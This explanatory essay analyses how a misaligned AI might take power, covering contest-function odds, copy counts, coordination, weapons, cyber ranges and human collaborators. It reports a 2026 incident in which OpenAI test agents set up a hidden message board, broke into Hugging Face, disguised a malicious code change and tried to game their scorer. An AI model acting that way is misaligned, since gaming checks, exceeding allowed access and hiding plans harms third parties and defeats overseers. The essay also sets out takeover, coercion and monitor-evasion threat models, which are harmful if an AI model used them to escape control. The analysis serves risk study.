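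Part of this disagreement is about how to define intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining it as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By that definition, Patel says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this result, but intelligence in that sense does not necessarily bring power.

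The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be better than us at planning and plotting as well as mathematics, so it would have more of whatever mental skills help politicians win. But it wouldn't start with a politician's money, fame or allies, which Lee thinks matter at least as much.

The book argues that an intelligent agent can produce the physical means it lacks. In a parable that Alexander quotes, gods compete to see whose creatures will rule the earth, and the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The others point out that his apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god objects that no animal can think its way into orbit, since it would need a metabolism that makes rocket fuel. Humans reached the moon without such a metabolism, by building rockets.

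The parable illustrates how a mind that starts without resources can acquire them, but it is less useful for judging how long that would take. The apes take two million years to reach the moon, and no other species understands what they are doing. An AI would have to acquire its resources much faster, among people who could recognise what it was doing if, for example, it built a weapons factory.

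### How much experiments would slow an AI down

Lee reports that Yudkowsky and Soares guess a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. They describe a tree as a self-replicating factory that turns air into wood. They think an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes.

Lee uses the book's own reasoning against this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't predict what an AI will do because they grow it through training instead of designing its parts. Living things also grow, and are at least as complicated. Lee suspects that nobody, however clever, could predict them well enough to do without experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. He says the same of wars, elections and cultural change. Grace points out that some systems are chaotic, so small measurement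 errors soon ruin any forecast. She doubts that even a very advanced AI could predict the weather much further ahead than we can.

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this by saying the AI would run advanced simulations and extract everything it could from existing data. It would also build large safety margins into its designs so that they worked despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools. Kraus grants that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but he still doubts that microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy to invent, especially for an only moderately superhuman AI.

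A hypothetical weapon might take human scientists ten years to develop, with two years spent thinking and eight spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in less than a day, but it would still have to wait eight years for the experiments. If it also needed only a tenth of the experimental time, the project would take about ten months. Nearly four-fifths of the time saved would come from needing fewer or shorter experiments, and the speed of computer chips is no evidence that an AI could reduce experimental time in this way.

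Expert opinion lies between Lee's view and the one-week estimate. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At ten times the speed, a decade of research would take a year. That would be fast enough to upset any balance of power, but people would also have months to notice. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who say that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

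### Institutions and tools

Grace's deeper objection to Bostrom's starting point is that individual intelligence doesn't explain human success at all. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the discoveries of millions of other people and from the trade and communications that connect him to them. In Grace's view, a human-level mind achieves almost nothing ("A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes") without a society behind it.

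An AI slightly cleverer than any human wouldn't have slightly better technology than humanity, because no single human invented humanity's technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time. Grace says that expecting a single AI a little above von Neumann's level to outdo such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

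Grace concedes a lot, however. An AI can read most of what people have written down, and she guesses that AIs would be better than we are at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. They may therefore be even better placed to compete with us than the emphasis on individual intelligence suggests. She thinks what matters is the total amount of mental work that AIs devote to taking power, so the number of copies can matter as much as the quality of each one. AIs probably can't take over if all of them together are slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they match a million modern civilisations.

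People also get power from what society lets them do, and an AI may have no right to own property, hold office or receive wages. Grace sees this as a severe handicap. It is least severe for a successful schemer, because its owners will trust it with access they would deny to an AI they feared. Sable never needed legal rights, because humans believed it was curing them and gave it the computers it wanted.

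Tools also narrow an AI's capability margin over humans. Grace observes that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. Lee applies this to takeover by analogy with chess, where someone playing against a program can run a copy of it and make whatever moves it recommends, which gives an even chance of winning. He therefore asks whether the best AI will become "dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI", and he expects rival companies to catch up with any leader within months.

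Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep the second-best AI on their side. A reader of Grace's essay argues that two AIs working together would outperform a human working with even a loyal AI, because the human would slow things down. Grace accepts that consulting a tool is slower than having the skill yourself, but she thinks this matters much less for large tasks, such as a major scientific project, than for quick, minor ones. If she is right, human defenders would be at the greatest disadvantage in a cyberattack that lasted minutes and much closer to equal in a struggle that lasted months.

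### From a capability margin to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use a formula called a contest function to turn the strengths of two sides into a probability of victory. If A is the AI's effective strength and H is the humans', the AI's chance of winning is

P = A^m/(A^m + H^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. The weaker side has a fair chance of winning by luck when m is small, but nearly always loses when m is large. If the sides are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning whatever the value of m. The figures below set human strength at 100 and are only illustrative, because nobody has measured A, H or m for a conflict between humans and AI.

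| AI's strength (A) | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 67% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

When m is 3, the AI's chance rises from 11% to 89% as its strength doubles just twice, from 50 to 200. This bears on a dispute about whether AI will become dangerous suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. The company Mechanize denies that the division is sharp, in an essay that the commenter S.K. reposted with objections. Mechanize argues that there is a large continuum between powerless agents and those that could easily take over. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Both sides could be right, because an AI's strength could grow smoothly while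 its chance of winning rises sharply over a short stretch of that growth.

The formula also helps show where the objections about resources and experiments apply. Suppose effective strength is resources multiplied by a skill factor. Humans have resources of 100 and a skill factor of 1, and the AI starts with a thousandth of their resources, or 0.1. The AI then needs a skill factor of 1,000 to have an even chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that undiscovered science could supply a factor at least that large. Grace asks how much "headroom" there is for improvement above human performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and some parts of a conflict may be like that. If the AI's skill factor could not exceed 50, its strength would be at most 5, and its chance of winning would be at most about 5% when m is 1 and about 0.01% when m is 3.

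H should include only the strength that humans use against the AI. In the Sable story, humanity has armies, police forces and the ability to cut off electricity, but it doesn't use them against Sable because it doesn't know it has an enemy. If secrecy reduces H from 100 to 1, an AI with a strength of 10 does as well as one with a strength of 1,000 would do against a fully alert humanity. A moderately capable AI might therefore win without any of the extraordinary technology in the cavalry comparison, if it stayed hidden until it had won.

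People who are unsure about the capability margin can give middling probabilities even if they think any particular conflict would be one-sided. For example, someone who considers strengths of 10 and 1,000 equally likely, and sets m at 3, will put the AI's chance at 50%, though the contest wouldn't be close in either case.

### Chess as evidence

Chess players already use a contest function. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

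1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same formula with m = 1, if we treat a player's strength as increasing tenfold with every 400 rating points. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at roughly 2,000 points, which makes the best player 100,000 times as strong as the worst and gives an expected score of 99.999%. Differences in skill can therefore make the result of a chess game practically certain.

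Both players in chess start with sixteen pieces. Lee thinks this is why even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive in chess, and why the game is a poor guide to a conflict in which one side starts with nearly all the resources. A closer comparison is a game in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, such as a missing knight or queen. The handicap at which a program and a grandmaster score equally well measures how many pieces the program's extra skill is worth.

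Even the comparison with chess could overstate what intelligence can do outside the game. The rules of chess never change, and both players can see the whole board. A program can look many moves ahead because it can calculate exactly what each move will do, and it can practise by playing millions of games against itself. An AI planning a takeover couldn't practise against real governments, and it would have to guess at much of what they knew and how they would respond.

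A closed game could also understate the advantage. Even a brilliant chess program can't invent a new piece, bribe its opponent or make ten moves while the opponent thinks about one. The case for the AI depends largely on its ability to do such things. The grandmaster also knows from the start that he is in a game and who his opponent is, unlike the people in the Sable story.

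## The number of AI copies and how well they coordinate

An AI no more intelligent than its opponents might still defeat them if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky argues this in his Cold Takes post by imagining a planet of skilled people who can reach us only over the internet. If there were about as many of them as of us, their population grew quickly and they wanted to defeat us, we would have good reason to be afraid. He thinks the same is true of an equally large population of AIs without bodies.

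### Karnofsky's calculation

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and once training ends the developer can use the same computers to run copies. Karnofsky bases his figures for both costs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. He counts computing power in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run one copy for

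10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

The developer would have enough compute to run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky speaks of several hundred million copies, which is over a thousand times Google's workforce and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single model, and that running it costs a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using Cotra's running cost and changing nothing else would reduce the population to 30 million. But Karnofsky also chose a fairly low training cost, to match an early arrival, and he says using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would give a larger population.

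Humans would outnumber even 300 million AI copies. Working around the clock, the copies would put in about 2.6 trillion hours a year, while 5 billion people working 2,000 hours each would put in 10 trillion. If strength is proportional to hours worked, the contest function introduced earlier gives the AIs a 21% chance of winning if m = 1 and 2% if m = 3. If only a tenth of those people work against the AIs, the chances rise to 72% and 95%. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow, perhaps into the billions, as they earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

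The number of copies also depends on how much each one has to think. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined AIs that OpenAI tested in July 2026. Many of them ran for days and left records many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI withheld their computing budgets, so outsiders can't repeat Karnofsky's calculation for them. But suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing power as generating one, so the computing power used for training could generate 90 trillion tokens. If each copy gets through a million tokens a day, that is enough to run about 250,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The training size and daily token use are guesses, each copy might do several people's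 work, and a large company owns more computers than it uses for one training run. Still, if a model has to reason at great length to match a person, there could be far fewer copies than Karnofsky expects.

### Finding work for 300 million copies

A company that suddenly had 300 million new researchers might not know what to do with them. Even a firm with a thousand analysts needs managers to stop them duplicating or contradicting one another's work. Many products also need prototypes, trials and a regulator's approval before they earn money. If organizing the work and bringing products to market takes longer than rivals need to catch up, the copies may never earn the fortune Karnofsky expects.

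Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how serious the problem could be. If workers can't share a fraction s of a job, then n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose 5% of a job can't be divided among workers. A thousand workers would then finish it 19.6 times as fast as one worker, and 300 million would finish it 20 times as fast, so the extra workers would add almost nothing.

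But a takeover attempt involves many jobs. Copies could search thousands of computer systems for security holes at the same time, and each search would depend little on the others. They could also manage one another, and by the time human-level AI arrives, companies may have years of experience organising weaker AIs. The objection is therefore stronger against Karnofsky's account of how AIs would get rich than against his conclusion that they could win.

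He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. One AI might hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and earn the money to rent more computers. Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The initial number of AIs matters much less here, because even a few could multiply into a large population if there are enough computers for rent.

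### Why copies might cooperate, and why they might not

Karnofsky considers what would happen if the AIs coordinated against humans, without trying to prove that they would. But copies of one model have some advantages over human conspirators. They all had the same training, so if one has an aim its developers would reject, the others probably have it too. Each can also predict the others fairly well by considering what it would do in their place.

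Identical copies of an AI can still have conflicting goals. If two copies each aim to be the one that survives, they are rivals. Copies cooperate most easily when they aim for an outcome in the world, no matter which copy brings it about.

Copies may also share blind spots, whereas different people are less likely to overlook the same thing. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a computer system. If their chances are independent, 1,200 copies have a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. But if there is a 50% chance that the model can't recognise this kind of weakness at all, there is at least a 50% chance that every copy fails, even with 300 million of them.

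The copies would also have to keep their plan secret. They need a way to communicate, and a developer who finds it can read their messages or post some while posing as a copy. A schemer that can't tell whether a message is from another schemer or is a trap has reason to keep quiet. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. Similarity would help the AIs, because copies that reason alike might all keep the secret.

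### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for example by writing and running programs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the break-in. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

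OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and launched at least tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

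All the agents could download software from a service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI, they began using it for messages in May, when an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. On June 27, OpenAI's security staff linked some suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7.

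On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in Artifactory and use the folder names to write messages. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the internet on July 10. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to expose private files, and that afternoon another agent got the company's servers to run its commands. The agents ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private collections of code.

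Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. It knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's systems raised an alarm on July 19 about what seemed to be a separate problem. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence connecting its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

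### What the agents wanted

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

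Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. The exact proportions are uncertain because the two motives overlap and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

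With either motive, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not take control from humans, so the attack can't be used to estimate how often takeover attempts succeed. The investigators also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its public coding product would have made agents less than 1% as likely to break into systems outside their task. That result comes from the company itself, and a schemer with a strong aim of its own might be harder to restrain than an agent trying to pass a test.

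### How well the agents coordinated

The attack is better evidence about coordination. One agent with a large computing budget took over from the board's founder and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent. When the board became too crowded, agents set up personal mailboxes. They also understood messages that seemed too short for an outsider to understand, perhaps because copies working on similar tasks could fill in the missing context.

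Many agents took risks for the group. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't normally see how the scorer worked. Some left behind small programs that would message the board when the scorer read their flag. These agents would never see the result, and a mistake could make them fail. One of the programs revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Another agent volunteered to reset its own computer and never returned, and the others then warned against repeating the experiment.

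Other agents were less willing to make sacrifices. The one that first thought of the reporting programs removed its own shortly before submitting, because the program might have hurt its score. Agents also overwrote one another's files. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it, which human infiltrators could have exploited.

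The agents' false belief about the scorer was a shared blind spot. Any of them could have disproved it by submitting the calculated flag, but would then have stopped running before it could tell the others. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

More than a thousand agents organised themselves within days, without human managers, which weakens the objection that nobody could organise a large population of AIs. But the population Karnofsky describes is about 250,000 times as large, and the agents' work took place entirely on computers, where they could test most ideas quickly. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels. Other copies may not cooperate as readily without such training, although developers have a commercial reason to provide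 it.

Schemers would face a harder problem than these agents did. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with their own records were always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than humans. At least one agent acted deceptively towards Hugging Face, but the agents left their plans where OpenAI could read them. They also depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and the attack lost all its main coordinators.

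Stopping the agents didn't remove the code and key material they had left in Artifactory. On July 19, copies of a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. A population of AIs may therefore be able to continue an attack even if none of the copies that began it survive.

### Overseeing a swarm

Greenblatt's main conclusion from the investigation is that we lack good ways to understand or oversee the actions and goals of AI "swarms". The investigators had over a thousand records, most of them extremely long, so they had to rely on AIs to read them, and those AIs were about as capable as the ones they were investigating.

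The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the other agents' excuses. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as something harmless, but Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators caught no deliberate lies, but they couldn't rule them out. Humans would rely even more on AI to oversee a larger swarm, and if they used copies of the same model, those copies might share the swarm's aims.

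Testing agents one at a time might not reveal how dangerous they are as a group. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that individually safe agents often don't form a safe group, and that copies may go wrong together. Most of the agents with impossible tasks could have done little harm alone, but once they found the shared board, each could use what the others had discovered.

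Overseeing a large population would also be expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to study roughly 1,300 records, or about $300 each. At that price, studying one such record for each of 300 million copies would cost around $90 billion. Overseers could save money by reading a random sample. If 1% of the copies are plotting and their records show it, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one plotter. But the overseers would still have to recognise the plotting and act on it. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and let the test continue.

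## Whether weapons and cyberattacks could defeat humanity

Even 300 million well-coordinated copies of an AI would need a way to make people give up control. Weapons and cyberattacks are the obvious candidates. Whether they would be enough depends partly on the AI's aim, because killing everyone is much harder than making people obey.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might kill every human with nuclear weapons, engineered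 pathogens or changes to the climate. They did not examine whether an AI would want to do so.

The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer thinks that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every one. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. RAND also considered how an AI might start such a war. A government could give it a part in launch decisions, or it could deceive the people who make them or gain unauthorised control of the systems involved. RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, concludes that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by nuclear war.

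Vermeer's team at RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them after its power stations and data centres had lost their staff.

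The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but finds it unclear what an AI would contribute. Anyone who tried it, human or AI, would have to run a vast chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors.

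Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three cases. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use weapons that nobody has thought of, and a study of known threats can't measure the risk from such weapons.

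### Whether an AI could get the laboratory work done

An AI can't grow a virus by itself. RAND assumes it would need either human help or generally capable robots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with this kind of work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

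Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

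Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. AI models have improved since mid-2025, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A scheming AI would know what it wanted done and might find trained biologists to do it. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous procedure. The 5.2% result is therefore a poor guide to what an AI with expert helpers could do, but it does suggest that a model's high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much it helps with laboratory work.

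### Coercing people instead of killing them

RAND studied extinction, but a takeover can succeed while nearly everyone survives. If an AI wants only control, two of RAND's four requirements become much weaker. The AI doesn't have to want everyone dead or run without human maintainers right away, because it can keep them alive and working. It can also ignore a few thousand people on remote islands who can't stop it. But it still needs control over important physical systems, and it must deceive people until it is strong enough to act openly.

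An AI that had already won could also take decades to kill everyone, or do so as a side effect of industrial expansion, which Greenblatt thinks is the most likely route to extinction. So even if extinction is very hard to cause as the first step of a takeover, as RAND found, it could still be a likely result of one.

An attacker can destroy people's ability to resist or coerce them into giving up. The Netherlands had about nine million people, but its army surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. German troops had already invaded, however, and could occupy the country afterwards. Over the following year, German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, a much larger share of the population, but Britain kept fighting.

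Some weapons suit coercion better than others. A nuclear arsenal is useful as a threat even if nobody fires it. A pandemic is harder to use this way, because the AI couldn't stop it once it was released and might lose the technicians it depended on. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable does gain power from a plague, but only because people don't know who caused it. Gases that heat the planet would act slowly, which would give people time to find the factories producing them.

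A threat works only if people would lose less by giving in than by refusing. Suppose the death of everyone counts as a loss of 100 and permanent rule by an AI as a loss of 50. The AI threatens to kill a tenth of humanity, a loss of 10, unless people surrender all power. If people believe they would stay free by refusing, they should refuse, even if they are certain the AI will carry out the threat. But suppose the AI asks only for control of one country's ports, a loss of 2. People should then give in if they think the AI is more than 20% likely to carry out its threat. After 25 such concessions, they would have lost as much as if they had surrendered at the start. People who foresaw this might refuse the first demand, as governments sometimes refuse to pay any ransom.

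The AI would also have to coerce, disarm or win over every government strong enough to stop it. If each of the nine nuclear-armed governments had an independent 80% chance of giving in, the chance that all nine did would be 13%. In practice their decisions would affect one another, since seeing one government surrender might make others lose hope or fight harder.

The AI would also lose the advantage of secrecy if it made an open threat. It could stay hidden by posing as a government or a criminal gang, but then it could hardly demand power for itself.

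### What command of military systems would add

An AI with its own servers but no weapons might try to take over an existing army's weapons. People might even put it in command of them, as Bales and colleagues warn in the case of military drones. It could also use civilian machines. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update alone might one day turn millions of widely sold robots into bodies for hostile AI. RAND adds that properly applying existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risk.

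When an attacker captures weapons, it gains strength and the defenders lose the same amount. Suppose the AI has a strength of 10 and the humans have 100 in the contest function introduced earlier, with m = 3. The AI's chance of winning is then 0.1%. If it captures a quarter of the humans' strength, it has 35 against their 75, and its chance rises to about 9%. If it captures half, it has 60 against 50, and its chance is about 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the odds could change quickly if armies came to rely on a few networks that an AI could seize.

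Automated weapons would also remove a traditional obstacle to seizing power. A general who plans a coup depends on soldiers, some of whom may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, whereas an AI that controls a drone fleet's software doesn't need their obedience. It would still need people to supply fuel, ammunition and repairs, at least until it had machines that could do this. If other countries kept their forces on separate networks, the AI would also have to break into those networks or defeat those forces.

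RAND has also studied how officials might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a massive cyberattack. About a week later in the game's timeline, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's computer networks and controlled drones, robots, and water and power supplies.

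The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An AI could benefit if a government wrongly blamed China, since the government might retaliate against China and leave the AI alone. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. But the designers of the exercise built that spread into the scenario, so the result isn't evidence that an AI could spread that far.

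### How well AI can break into a network

The evidence about the break-in itself is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so, and it completed 22 steps on average.

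AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version had completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control machinery. The April version had got stuck in that range's ordinary computer systems.

Both networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start and did not penalize them for actions that would set off alarms. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

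AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

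The models had some help. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, and a mistake in setting up the range let them reach internal systems sooner than intended, though without login details. The range had automated protection, but some common defences were off and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. They also don't show that it could evade a capable security team. But Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

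### From one network to many

An AI could attack many networks without much money. At $168 each, attacking 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. Keeping control of them would be harder, because real defenders can change passwords, fix the flaw and disconnect machines. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents within days, although copies of another model later got back in.

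Suppose defenders have a probability e of expelling the AI from any network it holds on a given day, and the AI has a probability b of retaking any network it has lost. In the long run, the share of networks it holds is

b/(b + e)

If e is 10% and b is 30%, the AI holds 75% of the networks at any one time. If defenders repair the flaw it was using and b drops to 1%, it holds only 9%. Its chances therefore depend heavily on whether it can find new flaws faster than defenders can repair old ones. Defenders could use their own AI systems to speed up the repairs.

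The AI's chances also depend on how many networks it needs to control at once. Suppose there are 20 essential networks, and the AI controls each one 75% of the time, independently of the others. It would then control all 20 at once only 0.3% of the time, but at least half of them more than 99% of the time. An AI that wanted to run the world's infrastructure might need nearly all of them, while one that wanted to frighten governments into concessions could manage with far fewer. But real networks would not be independent. A flaw in shared software could let the AI into many of them at once, and fixing that flaw could later shut it out of them.

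Control of a computer doesn't always give lasting control of the machinery attached to it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate the switches by hand. That remedy works only where the equipment still has manual controls and people know how to use them.

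## Human collaborators

Ukrainian power companies could undo the effects of a 2015 cyberattack because they had people who could go to the switches. An AI without a body would have to recruit people for such work, and each recruit might fail or give the AI away.

### What people could supply

A human collaborator has a legal identity, so they can open a bank account, register a company, pass a cloud provider's identity checks and sign a lease. Through them, an AI could control things it can't legally own, such as a warehouse full of servers. Technicians could do laboratory and factory work. Some collaborators could have inside access, such as an engineer at an AI company who may be able to copy a model's weights, or a ministry clerk who can read papers that aren't on any network.

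Officials could use their political influence to protect a rogue AI. If a government wanted to cut the power to a data centre it was using, a minister collaborating with the AI might delay the order for a week by insisting that hospitals depended on the data centre.

A scheming AI that its developer still trusts can work through the company's staff, accounts and servers, so it may need few recruits or none. An escaped AI would need more, and Karnofsky's escape scenario includes a few human allies. A few people couldn't keep power stations and chip factories running, but they might be enough to start a takeover attempt.

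### Helpers who don't know what they are doing

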